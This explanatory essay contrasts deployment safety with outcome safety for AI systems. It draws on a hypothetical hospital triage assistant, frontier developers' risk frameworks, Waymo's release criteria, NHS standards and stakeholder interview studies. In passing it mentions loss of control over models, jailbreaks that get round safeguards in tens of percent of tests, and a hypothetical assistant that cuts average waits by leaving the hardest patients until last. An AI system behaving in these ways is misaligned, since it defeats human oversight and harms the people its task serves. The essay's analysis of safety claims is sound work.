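# How stakeholders define safety for AI systems: deployment safety and outcome safety

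## What are the two meanings of "safe" when it is said of an AI system?

People use "safe" in two senses when they describe an AI system, and they often fail to distinguish them. Deployment safety means that putting the system into operation carries acceptable risk. Outcome safety means that people come to no more harm with the system in use than they would under some alternative.

"Deployment safety" and "outcome safety" are not standard terms. Engineers who make deployment claims talk about tolerable risk, or unreasonable risk in the car industry, while people who study outcomes talk about injury rates, deaths or patient safety. The closest existing pair of terms comes from road engineering, where a road has normative safety if it meets design standards and substantive safety if it has a good crash record, and it can have either without the other.

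### A hospital buys a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse types in the complaint and the vital signs, and the assistant proposes an urgency level. The nurse can accept the level or change it. Patients are then seen in order of urgency.

Before signing a contract for an AI triage assistant, a hospital's medical director asks the vendor whether it is safe. The vendor says yes, because its engineers ran the assistant on the records of past patients, found that it seldom rated a seriously ill person too low, and added a rule that sends anyone with chest pain straight to a nurse. This may be an honest and correct answer about the product, but the director is asking about the patients. She wants to know whether more or fewer of them will get worse in the waiting room next winter than do now, when nurses sort patients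 alone. That depends on things the vendor never tested: how crowded the department gets, whether nurses still look carefully at a patient the assistant has rated low, and whether a doctor is free when it rates one high.

### Hazard, harm and risk

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often use "risk", "hazard" and "harm" interchangeably. The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, published by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the emergency department, a heart attack that the assistant rates as a minor complaint is a hazard, and the heart muscle that the patient loses while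 waiting is the harm. The risk depends on how likely and how severe that loss is.

ISO/IEC split the probability of harm further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In this example, these are how many heart attack patients arrive, how often the assistant underrates one, and how often somebody notices in time. The vendor's tests address the second of these. Two hospitals with identical software can therefore have quite different risks if only one has a nurse who walks round the waiting room every half hour.

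Some risk always remains after safeguards are in place, and engineers call it residual risk. The same guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where a tolerable risk is one that society's current values accept in the given context. This is much weaker than protection from all hazards, which is what the public tends to take "safe" to mean. The guide therefore advises drafters to avoid the word where they can and name the objective instead, as in a "slip resistant" floor covering rather than a "safe" one. A vendor who followed this advice would replace "safe" with a less comforting but more useful claim, such as that the assistant "seldom rates seriously ill patients too low".

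### Developer, deployer, user, affected person

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system (EU law calls it the provider). The deployer uses the system in its own work or service. A user interacts with the system, and an affected person bears the consequences of its use, whether or not they interact with it.

One company can be both developer and deployer. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of OpenAI, which develops and deploys the chatbot ChatGPT. But if OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

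In the hospital, the vendor is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the triage nurses are the users. The patients are affected persons, and many of them will never learn that the assistant exists. If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, there are two developers, and the vendor and the hospital may both know little about the underlying model. Habli (2025) writes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that organisations deploying general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and its training data that they would need to judge how likely harm is.

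These roles matter because the people who vouch for a system are mostly not the people it can hurt. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts judged users and affected people the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey measured expert opinion, not harm, but the hospital has a similar division between the people responsible for a system and the people at risk from it.

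### Two sentences with blanks

The difference between the two claims is easiest to see when each stands as a full sentence with its blanks showing.

- **Deployment safety:** system X, for use P, in setting S, with safeguards G, carries acceptable risk.
- **Outcome safety:** using X in S causes population N no more harm of kind H over time T than comparator C.

A speaker who says "X is safe" fills in only one of the eight blanks. The listener fills in the rest, perhaps with something the speaker never had in mind. For the triage assistant, changing any one blank could make a true claim false.

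| Blank | One way to fill it | Another way, which could reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| X, the system | The version that the vendor tested | The version after a summer update |
| P, the use | Proposing a level for a nurse to confirm | Ordering the queue with no nurse involved |
| S, the setting | A city hospital with triage nurses on every shift | A small hospital with one nurse at night |
| G, the safeguards | Chest pain goes straight to a nurse | The same rule, which staff have turned off because it fired too often |
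| N, the population | All adults who arrive | Patients who speak little of the local language |
| H, the kind of harm | Deaths in the department | Hours of untreated pain |
| T, the time | The first three months, with the vendor's staff on site | The second year |
| C, the comparator | Nurses sorting alone, as before | Nurses plus the extra colleague whom the same money would pay for |

P and G appear only in the deployment sentence. A developer can vouch for an intended use with stated safeguards, and should allow for foreseeable misuse. Outcomes depend on everything people do with the system, including uses the manual forbids, and on how the safeguards work in practice, including under bad conditions. X has to be the whole system, not just the model inside it. François and colleagues describe safety as at least as much a property of systems as of models, and the table supports this, since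 most of its rows have nothing to do with the model.

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and then asks to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. A hospital manager might accept a small rise in missed heart attacks in return for much shorter queues, while the patients having those heart attacks might not. Habli thinks patients or their trusted representatives should have a part in the decision, because acceptability is a social question, not a technical one.

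Habli also notes the difficulty of deciding which harms H should include. Safety engineers have traditionally counted physical damage and, more recently, psychological and environmental damage. Some writers on AI would add discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. Habli would keep the established methods for physical and psychological harm at the centre and include the wider harms where they are causally relevant. These harms are hard to separate in triage. If the assistant gives patients from one ethnic group a lower priority than their symptoms warrant, they wait longer, and the discrimination causes medical injury.

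Choosing outcome safety also leaves open what the system should be compared with. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, list four conditions under which someone could consider an AI system safe: it harms nobody, it does more good than harm, it causes less harm than the system it replaces, or it has the potential to cause less harm than that system in the future. All four concern effects, but each would give the hospital a different verdict. Every triage arrangement harms someone, including triage by nurses, so none meets the first condition. An assistant that injures some patients could meet the second if it speeds up care for enough others. The fourth is the easiest for the vendor to defend, because no record of present harm could refute a claim about future potential.

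A hospital can check a system's safety only by comparing the system with what it replaces. Even so, Habli warns against treating clinicians' past performance as the main benchmark for clinical AI, because that record may be a poor guide in new or unforeseen situations.

### Two decisions to deploy

"Deployment" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the vendor releasing the assistant for sale or hospital staff switching it on.

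The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a separate standard for each decision. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains them to organisations that buy health software. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must identify the clinical risks of its product and reduce them to an acceptable level. Under DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the product must make its own assessment for its own premises, including changes to workflow, staff training and links with other systems. The manufacturer must hand over its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use, and tell the buyer about any risk controls the buyer must carry out. For example, if the safety case relies on a nurse confirming every rating, the hospital must provide the nurse. Under NHS guidance, adopters should not take on technology that fails the standards.

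By Shahidipour's account, the standards would cover a triage assistant that forms part of the hospital's IT system but not one that is a standalone medical device. In 2025 NHS England ran eleven focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that every group found important matters missing from the standards, including the governance of AI, and that participants wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Both assessments are about deployment safety. Each ends in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a hospital could pass both without learning whether its patients fare better than they did with nurses alone.

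When one firm holds both roles, it makes the two decisions together. Waymo builds an automated driving system and also runs the taxi service that uses it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how the company's internal Safety Board approves a new release and at the same time decides how many miles the fleet may drive and where. This lets the people who know the system best fit its use to its limits, but it also means that no separate buyer, like the hospital's medical director, asks a second set of questions.

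### What people judge, and when they judge it

Deployment safety concerns the system in operation, while outcome safety concerns the effects of its use. This distinction is separate from the question of when people judge safety. Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, distinguish prospective from retrospective analysis. A prospective analysis estimates before deployment how a driving system will perform, using simulation, closed courses and tests on public roads. A retrospective analysis uses observations made after deployment, which eventually confirm the estimate or, presumably, fail to. They write that the two are "often confused" and that this has led people to misdescribe how companies approve their vehicles.

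The distinction between prospective and retrospective claims only partly matches the one between deployment safety and outcome safety. A decision to deploy must come before use, and injuries can be counted only after they happen, but people can make either kind of safety claim before or after a release, as Waymo does. Before a release, Waymo's staff predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare the figure with a benchmark from human drivers. This forecast is a claim about outcomes that specifies a kind of harm and a comparator. After a release, they monitor the fleet for sources of risk that nobody had previously accepted, and can suspend some or all of the service. They are then deciding again whether the system is safe to deploy, and they don't have to wait for an injury to do so.

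The hospital could do the same. Before buying the assistant, its director could ask for a forecast of harm based on the vendor's error rates and her own patient numbers. Six months later, she could learn that an update has made the assistant underrate small children, and switch it off before any child is harmed.

Evidence about outcomes is generally stronger after the fact, but even then the causal claim in the outcome sentence needs support. A patient who collapsed in the waiting room might have collapsed under the old system too. Habli separates anticipating an AI system's consequences from explaining afterwards how it led to them, and he notes that in clinical decision support the system's influence is indirect, since a clinician is expected to make the final decision. A forecast rests on weaker evidence, but it is available when the director has to sign.

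A good safety record also doesn't establish that the next version is safe. Waymo's review approves one configuration of hardware and software for one deployment, and reviewers may use data from earlier configurations only where it remains relevant to how the new one behaves. Retrospective evidence about an earlier version therefore becomes part of the prospective case for the new one, but it counts for less the more the system has changed.

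## What do developers, deployers, regulators and the people affected each mean by safety?

The vendor and the medical director in the hospital example meant different things by "safe", and real organisations differ in a similar way. Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly make claims about deployment, and they define catastrophic harms more exactly than ordinary ones. Hospitals want to know whether a tool will do more good than harm for their own patients. Patients often trust the hospital's judgement that a tool is safe, and some of the harms they fear are not medical.

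### Frontier developers

OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it uses the phrase "deployment safety" itself. Its web page *Deployment safety* collects the company's system cards, which report how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI says the page shares its technical work on making systems safe, including how deployed models perform in evaluations, the risks it measures and the steps it takes to improve. All of this bears on whether a model is fit for use. The description does not cover how many people are harmed, or whether they would have done better without the product.

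OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition currently covers four kinds of risk: large cyberattacks; attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

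OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. When it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This is almost entirely a claim about deployment safety, because it concerns a system, its safeguards and a judgement of acceptable risk. OpenAI, which wants to release the model, also makes that judgement, though it may consult outside experts.

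A per-incident threshold works for disasters but misses harm that accumulates. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand homes, no single incident would come near the threshold of 50. OpenAI's definition is open-ended, so it could include those deaths, but they fit none of its four categories. The company addresses other harms elsewhere. For example, its deployment safety page lists a document on a classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

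OpenAI's risk tiers include a kind of baseline. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This measures what a novice could do with the model, which is easier to test than how many people will get hurt. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI doubts that testing a model before release is the best approach. It thinks monitoring after release may work better, so it expects to learn about this risk largely from use.

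In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) discuss an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework. The framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, beyond which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds safeguards. At one level of safeguard, DeepMind proposed a safety case for keeping the number of incidents below a prescribed figure, which sounds like a promise about outcomes. McDermid and colleagues find this puzzling, because with harms this severe any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest that an "incident" might mean an occasion when a safeguard comes into play, with other safeguards still behind it. On that reading, the target limits how often safeguards are tested, and an incident need not harm anyone.

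### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call the frontier developers' approach upstream safety, which concerns a model's general capabilities and the controls its developer can add. Downstream safety, the traditional engineering approach, concerns a system in the place where people use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. A list of the robot's capabilities, which are the same in both places, would not show either problem.

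Engineers have tried to assess components separately from their use, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle, or some mixture, and the analyst has to cover every arrangement instead of just the one the manufacturer will build. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

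Upstream and downstream engineers also expect very different failure rates. A downstream target might be at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation. In upstream tests of language models, "jailbreaks", or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, can succeed in tens of percent of cases. McDermid and colleagues note that this looks far from acceptable, but ask whether it really is. That depends on what people would do with the output, which upstream frameworks cover only briefly.

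Downstream safety and outcome safety both concern real settings, but downstream engineers usually work before release, and their safety case supports a decision to deploy. Unlike upstream testers, they name particular people and hazards, so later events can show whether they were right. A hospital using a triage assistant built on another organization's language model would want both upstream and downstream work. The model's developer may have excellent evidence that it won't help anyone make a nerve agent, but that evidence doesn't show whether the assistant will recognize a heart attack.

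McDermid and colleagues would like upstream findings to feed into downstream analysis. Researchers know that AI systems can perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, an engineer would have to turn this general weakness into specific questions, such as whether the two countries have different road signs, and whether matching signs have the same meaning and size. Size matters because it affects how far away the car can detect a sign. McDermid and colleagues present this as a subject for research, and they describe their scheme for classifying such weaknesses as speculative.

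### Doing what it was built to do

A system can do exactly what its developer intended and still hurt people. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, accuses AI developers of overlooking this when they treat safety as "value alignment", making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, a requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of requirement because what those people want depends on their values. Safety concerns harm to others, which a system can cause whether or not it meets its requirements.

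Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A corresponding safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. A car that always makes its turn by cutting off other road users meets the first requirement but violates the second. Similarly, a triage assistant designed to reduce the average wait might succeed by leaving the most time-consuming patients until last.

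An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not hurting people, so a properly aligned car would not endanger anyone. Khlaaf replies that even a system built with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications still produce hazards that nobody has explored. This doesn't quite prove that alignment and safety differ in principle, since a perfect specification would presumably rule out every harm. But no developer has a perfect specification, so risk assessments are still needed in practice.

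Car engineers have come to a similar view. They used to look for failures and assume that a vehicle working as designed was safe. McDermid and colleagues report that as vehicles became more autonomous, engineers also began to assess the "safety of the intended function", and the industry now has a standard for this.

McDermid and colleagues at York disagree with Khlaaf about methods. Khlaaf rejects using some established safety techniques for AI because engineers devised them for hardware that fails at random, whereas software fails because of its design. McDermid and colleagues would rather adapt these techniques. Both insist that an assessor has to know where and how a system will operate, and Khlaaf considers it not feasible to evaluate the risks of general-purpose models until someone specifies this.

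### Regulators and hospitals

Regulators typically judge a product within their own field. In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for AI that plans ships' voyages, whatever general-purpose model it was built on. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software as a medical device for an intended use. Assessments under the NHS standards for health software end with a judgement that the remaining clinical risk is acceptable.

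Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, describe how a large American health system built its own process for reviewing AI tools. In March and April 2024 the team interviewed 23 people from the system: three executives, six senior managers in risk, compliance and law, four data developers, five clinicians and five patients. Interviewees wanted reviewers to weigh possible harm to patients against expected benefits, and wanted a human involved in any medical decision made with AI. They also asked reviewers to consider that rigorous evidence on new tools may be scarce, and that a tool's developer may have used data from patients quite different from the health system's own.

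Interviewees put patient safety and outcomes first, but they also wanted the review to consider effects on employees. Several worried that a slow, bureaucratic process would leave the health system behind the market. Wells and colleagues mostly pool the answers, so readers can't tell whether the patients shared this worry or only the executives did.

The resulting process treats FDA clearance as one of many factors. In an in-depth review, a tool cleared for exactly the hospital's intended use still scores "moderate risk" on the clearance question. Reviewers also ask whether there is substantial evidence, including evidence from similar settings, that benefits outweigh risks. If the answer is no or uncertain, they class the tool as high risk. A hospital can therefore class an FDA-cleared product as high risk without either the hospital or the regulator being wrong, because the hospital is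 assessing net benefit on its own wards.

Hospitals also count harms that a device regulator might not. Wells and colleagues have reviewers look for damage to trust between patients and clinicians, unequal access to the tool, and software that ranks job applicants. A governance committee decides what to do about high-risk tools and can reject a tool that would create an intolerable risk "for the organization". That wording covers lawsuits and bad publicity as well as injured patients. The interests of a hospital and its patients may differ, so a hospital could reject a helpful tool for fear of being sued or adopt a mediocre one to save money.

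### An insulin pump, a depression score and a medication review

Three interview studies give more detail on the views of clinicians and patients. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews about an imagined insulin pump, held between May and November 2019. The interviewees were four former intensive care patients and thirteen staff from one English hospital, along with five technology developers and four people from regulation, certification and standards work.

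The interviews centred on a 68-year-old diabetic with sepsis. At present a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, sets the pump and adjusts the insulin as blood sugar changes. In a more automated version, barcodes replace the manual checks and the pump programs itself. In an autonomous version, the pump also measures blood sugar continuously and changes the dose within set limits.

In every group, some people thought AI could make care safer, since a pump doesn't get tired or distracted. Sujan and colleagues caution that people expected the same of earlier automation, and that accident investigations have shown this view to be too simple. They conclude that safety work on medical AI focuses too much on the technology and should cover the whole system of care, including the relationship between patients and clinicians. They also think developers need to know more about existing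 safety standards.

Some patients and staff assumed that if a technology was in use, it must be safe. One patient said people trust whatever the NHS proposes because "the brand has said this is okay". This is trust in the institution, and it isn't based on how anyone developed or tested the pump. It could be reasonable if the hospital has checked the product carefully, but if the hospital has relied on the vendor, the patient is trusting a company she has never heard of.

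The second study, *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026), concerned a real algorithm that estimates a pregnant patient's risk of depression after the birth. The American interviewees were 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers (the paper's table of participants lists ten developers). The patients and professionals saw a mock-up of the tool with an invented patient's results. The tool recommended a mental health referral when the risk exceeded 30%.

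All three groups wanted to minimize harm, but they had different harms in mind. Health professionals stressed bias in the model. Developers talked about involving patients and clinicians early to find problems during development. Patients feared stigma, and some feared that a high score would lead child protection officers to take their baby away. Even a correct prediction could cause this harm, so improving the model's accuracy wouldn't remove it, and a study that measured only rates of depression wouldn't detect it.

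The groups also differed over what they needed from the tool. A health professional shown a score of 32% didn't know whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist. Developers saw choosing between an accurate model and an understandable one as a technical trade-off, while patients and professionals found that it made the result harder to trust and act on. Patients thought the health system or their clinician should decide whether an algorithm was safe, but most cared more about who would help them if a prediction was wrong. Developers and professionals favoured shared responsibility, which could easily leave such a patient without anyone to turn to for help.

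The third study, *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* (Linder, Du and colleagues, 2026), examined attitudes to generative AI as an aid to medication reviews, in which a clinician goes through all the medicines a patient takes. Between September and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 12 people with dementia in the UK and held two focus groups with 14 unpaid carers. Most participants supported the idea, provided that developers had properly tested the tool and that a qualified person had the final say. Their worries included invented information, mix-ups between patients' data, hackers, and who would be liable for an injury. One participant with dementia asked whether clinicians would lose the ability to do the reviews themselves, and whether the NHS could go back if the system failed.

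Participants compared the tool with the care they had received. Some described rushed appointments in which a clinician read questions aloud, and some had never had a review. Linder and colleagues cite research suggesting that at most half of eligible UK patients get one each year. A participant with many conditions thought AI might do better than a doctor who could discuss only one of them at a time. This claim compares the tool's outcomes with those of the care patients receive, which is a much lower standard than the careful review a developer might choose for a test.

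Small interview studies can show that a concern exists and how people reason about it. One mother's fear of losing her child is enough to alert developers to a possible harm they may have missed. Finding out how many mothers share that fear would take a survey, and finding out how often it comes true would take case records. The samples are also too small to establish what a whole profession thinks. Four people cannot represent all regulators, and Sujan's team sought a range of views but did not try to keep interviewing until no new ones appeared.

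Each study also has its own bias. Benda and colleagues asked about an algorithm that members of their own team had built, and recruited some participants through personal contacts. Half the carers in the dementia study were 40 or younger and eleven of the fourteen were men, which may have made the group more comfortable with technology than most carers. Linder and colleagues add that some participants may have raised no concerns because they didn't know about the weaknesses of generative AI. Sujan's interviews took place three years before ChatGPT was released. In all three studies, people were reacting to a description or a mock-up of a tool they hadn't used, so their answers are evidence of what they mean by safety but not of whether these tools are safe.

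*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 qualitative studies and grouped most of the findings under five headings: benefits, professional roles, communication, technical and financial problems, and ethical, cultural and regulatory matters. Staff at more than one hospital therefore probably connect AI with changes to their jobs and their conversations with patients. But combining interview studies doesn't show what percentage of nurses hold a given view.

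### Amazon and the ACLU

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) uses a 2018 case, in which two organisations reached opposite verdicts on the same product, to show how vague "safety" can be. The product was Amazon's Rekognition, a cloud facial recognition service that let customers supply their own images and choose their own settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, loaded it with public arrest photographs and searched for matches with members of Congress. The software wrongly matched several members, and 40% of those it misidentified were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was biased and unsafe for uses such as policing.

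Amazon replied that the ACLU had misused its facial recognition software. The ACLU had set the confidence threshold for reporting a match lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious task, and a lower threshold produces more false matches. Amazon's researchers also objected that the ACLU hadn't explained how it assembled its set of photographs, so nobody could tell how much bias came from the photographs themselves.

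Amazon was defending a claim about deployment, with the higher threshold as the safeguard, while the ACLU was predicting an outcome, that police use of the system would harm people of colour. Both could have been right. Amazon's reply is a fair criticism of the test but a weak defence of the system in practice, because customers could use a lower threshold, as the ACLU had. The ACLU's test showed that false matches were possible, but not how often they would lead to a wrongful arrest. Settling the matter would have required knowing which thresholds police forces used and what officers did after a match.

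Dobbe and colleagues trace the disagreement to a difference in obligations. Amazon had developed its settings through agreements with its customers, while the ACLU cared about assurances to the public, including people who had no such agreement. Better data would not remove this difference. Either one obligation takes priority, or both parties have to accept an outside standard.

Luke Stark, whom Dobbe and colleagues cite, takes a third position, in which neither the threshold nor the test matters. He argues that facial recognition pushes institutions towards discrimination because it ranks human features on a large scale, and he would regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone used it. He thinks even a perfectly accurate system would be harmful, which is the most extreme form of Khlaaf's point about intent.

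Dobbe and colleagues also mention residents of Phoenix, Arizona, who complained that Waymo, despite its regular safety reports, had never asked whether they wanted to be part of its "beta test". Their complaint would stand even if no Waymo car ever hit anyone, so whether it is about safety depends on whether being included in a test without being asked counts as harm.

### Which harms count

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a very broad definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, concentrated economic power, terrorism and AI systems that escape human control. They think many AI safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but that in practice researchers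 often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

They argue that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and that limiting the field to a favoured set of harms makes this harder. A field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, which research gets taken seriously and which experts governments listen to. If "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, researchers who study discrimination may be excluded from political discussions about safety, however serious the discrimination is.

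People who focus on catastrophes can answer that some harms are so large or irreversible that society can't rely on learning from them after they happen. A hospital can apologise for an unfair triage decision, compensate the patient and change the software, but nobody could do the same after a disaster that killed most of humanity. This is a good reason to give catastrophes priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept it without changing their definition, because judging harms on their merits includes judging their size, and a field that covers many kinds of harm can still spend most of its money on the worst risks.

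Safety engineers' objection to a wide definition is harder to answer. Their methods work best when they can trace a path from a hazard to an injury, and such a path is much harder to trace for a gradual loss of public trust. A wide definition can also hide conflicts between aims. Giving an AI system a patient's complete records might make a medication review safer for her health but reduce her privacy. If "safe" covers both, a vendor could call the tool safe without mentioning the trade-off. McDermid, Jia and Habli avoid this by treating safety as one ethical principle alongside others such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Developers would have to argue for each separately, and the trade-offs would need the agreement of affected people or their representatives.

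The narrow approach has a drawback too. An engineer who counted only physical injury could approve a tool that its users, like the mothers in the postpartum depression study, had good reason to fear. Habli's position would cover some of these cases because it also includes psychological harm and wider harms that are causally relevant. A mother who avoids treatment because she fears child protection officers may become seriously ill, so the social consequence is part of the medical risk. If she gets treatment and suffers only stigma, it is less clear that his approach would count the stigma as harm.

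Much of this dispute goes away once the parties separate a field of research from a claim about a product. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field, and their definition gives no test for whether a particular system is safe. Researchers can study every kind of harm while each safety claim names the harms it covers, much as the ISO/IEC guide recommends "slip resistant" over "safe". The parties would still disagree about where attention and money should go, and about which harms a developer must examine before release. The engineers' objection is weak on these questions, because a harm can deserve investigation even if nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

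The table simplifies each group's position. The row for patients and carers rests on interviews and focus groups with 53 people.

| Group | Usual claim | Harms counted | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The model's residual risk is acceptable for release | Disasters, defined most exactly; other harms in separate documents | Capability tests, expert attempts to break safeguards, monitoring |
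| Safety engineers | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | Mainly physical injury, sometimes environmental damage | Hazard analysis and a safety case |
| Regulators and standards bodies | The product's remaining risk is acceptable for its intended use | Harms within the body's own field | Risk assessments and other documents from manufacturers, and sometimes from deployers |
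| Hospitals | Benefits outweigh risks among their own patients | Harm to patients, staff and the organisation, including unfair treatment and lost trust | Results from similar settings, internal review, regular checks after launch |
| Clinicians | The tool gives advice that a professional can understand, question and act on | Biased or mistaken predictions, distress to patients | Accuracy figures, reasons for a result, clear recommendations |
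| Patients and carers | Someone they trust has checked the tool, and a professional has the final say | Wrong treatment, stigma, distress, loss of privacy, interference by the authorities | Approval by the health service, their clinician's judgement and, for some, accuracy figures |

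## How is it shown that a system is safe to deploy?

No single test can show that a system is safe to deploy. Developers work through a series of steps, at the end of which somebody accepts or refuses the risk that remains. For the triage assistant, the vendor's steps might look like this:

1. State the use and the setting. The assistant proposes an urgency level for adult patients and a nurse confirms it, in departments with a triage nurse on every shift.
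2. List the hazards. The assistant might underrate a heart attack, load another patient's vital signs, or stop working on a busy night.
3. Set acceptance criteria. The assistant may underrate no more than one in 500 seriously ill patients.
4. Test the assistant against the criteria, first on old records and then with nurses in simulated shifts.
5. Add safeguards where the results fall short, such as the rule about chest pain, and test again.
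6. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, given everything the tests and the hazard list have turned up.
7. Approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions.

The criteria should come before the tests, because a vendor who has seen the results can choose a standard that the product already meets. Some steps may need repeating, since a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, if the chest pain rule sends too many people to the nurse, everyone else waits longer.

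The final decision to deploy a system depends on somebody's judgement, so it matters whether that person understands the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think such understanding is becoming less certain, because companies are under pressure to release quickly and AI tools can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement that lists what she doesn't understand about the case and gives evidence that she can explain it, make predictions from it and challenge it. They tried the method on two scenarios and devised tests of understanding, but nobody has yet taken the tests.

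### Waymo's twelve criteria

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable. Favarò and colleagues note that both industry standards and regulators use this definition. It sets no numerical limit, so a company has to turn it into something its staff can check. Waymo does this by checking each proposed release of its driving system against twelve criteria, five of which deal most directly with crashes and behaviour on the road.

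To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo compares forecast collisions with the human benchmark, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Serious crashes are too rare to provide enough data on their own, so Waymo combines actual collisions with near misses and simulations of how events could have gone differently. It separates the results by severity because minor bumps are so much more common that they would otherwise hide changes in serious crashes. It also checks whether the release does worse than earlier ones.

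Collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver who pulls out without looking. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict as one benchmark. This is a stricter standard than the average human driver, since ordinary crash statistics include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. A scenario counts for the system if the system does better than the model driver at avoiding the crash or reducing the likely injuries, and against it if it does worse. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

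Waymo also tests whether its cars follow the rules of the road, because running a red light at an empty junction doesn't add to the collision rate. Its staff translate traffic laws into testable requirements, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and compare the predicted rate of certain violations with a target. They also examine a sample of violations individually.

A fleet could also be safer than human drivers overall but less safe around cyclists. Under the criterion for vulnerable road users, reviewers examine together the notable events from all the other criteria that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. This review is largely qualitative, though it draws on measured collision rates and test scores.

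The high-severity assessment covers situations where someone could be badly hurt. Reviewers check how the system performs in the dangerous scenarios they can foresee, and how often they still discover new ones. If they keep finding new ones, their list of scenarios is probably far from complete, and good results on it are weaker evidence that the system is safe.

The other seven criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of engineering requirements, software bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, monitoring of the fleet, and "impeded progress". Impeded progress is a criterion because a car that stopped whenever it was unsure would rarely hit anything but could block traffic or get stuck beside a fast road. Several criteria, including hazard analysis, concern whether staff have done their work properly as well as how well the car drives.

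Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that risks from such different sources cannot currently be added up into one number. The person responsible for each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to the Safety Board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and one failed indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so in the past.

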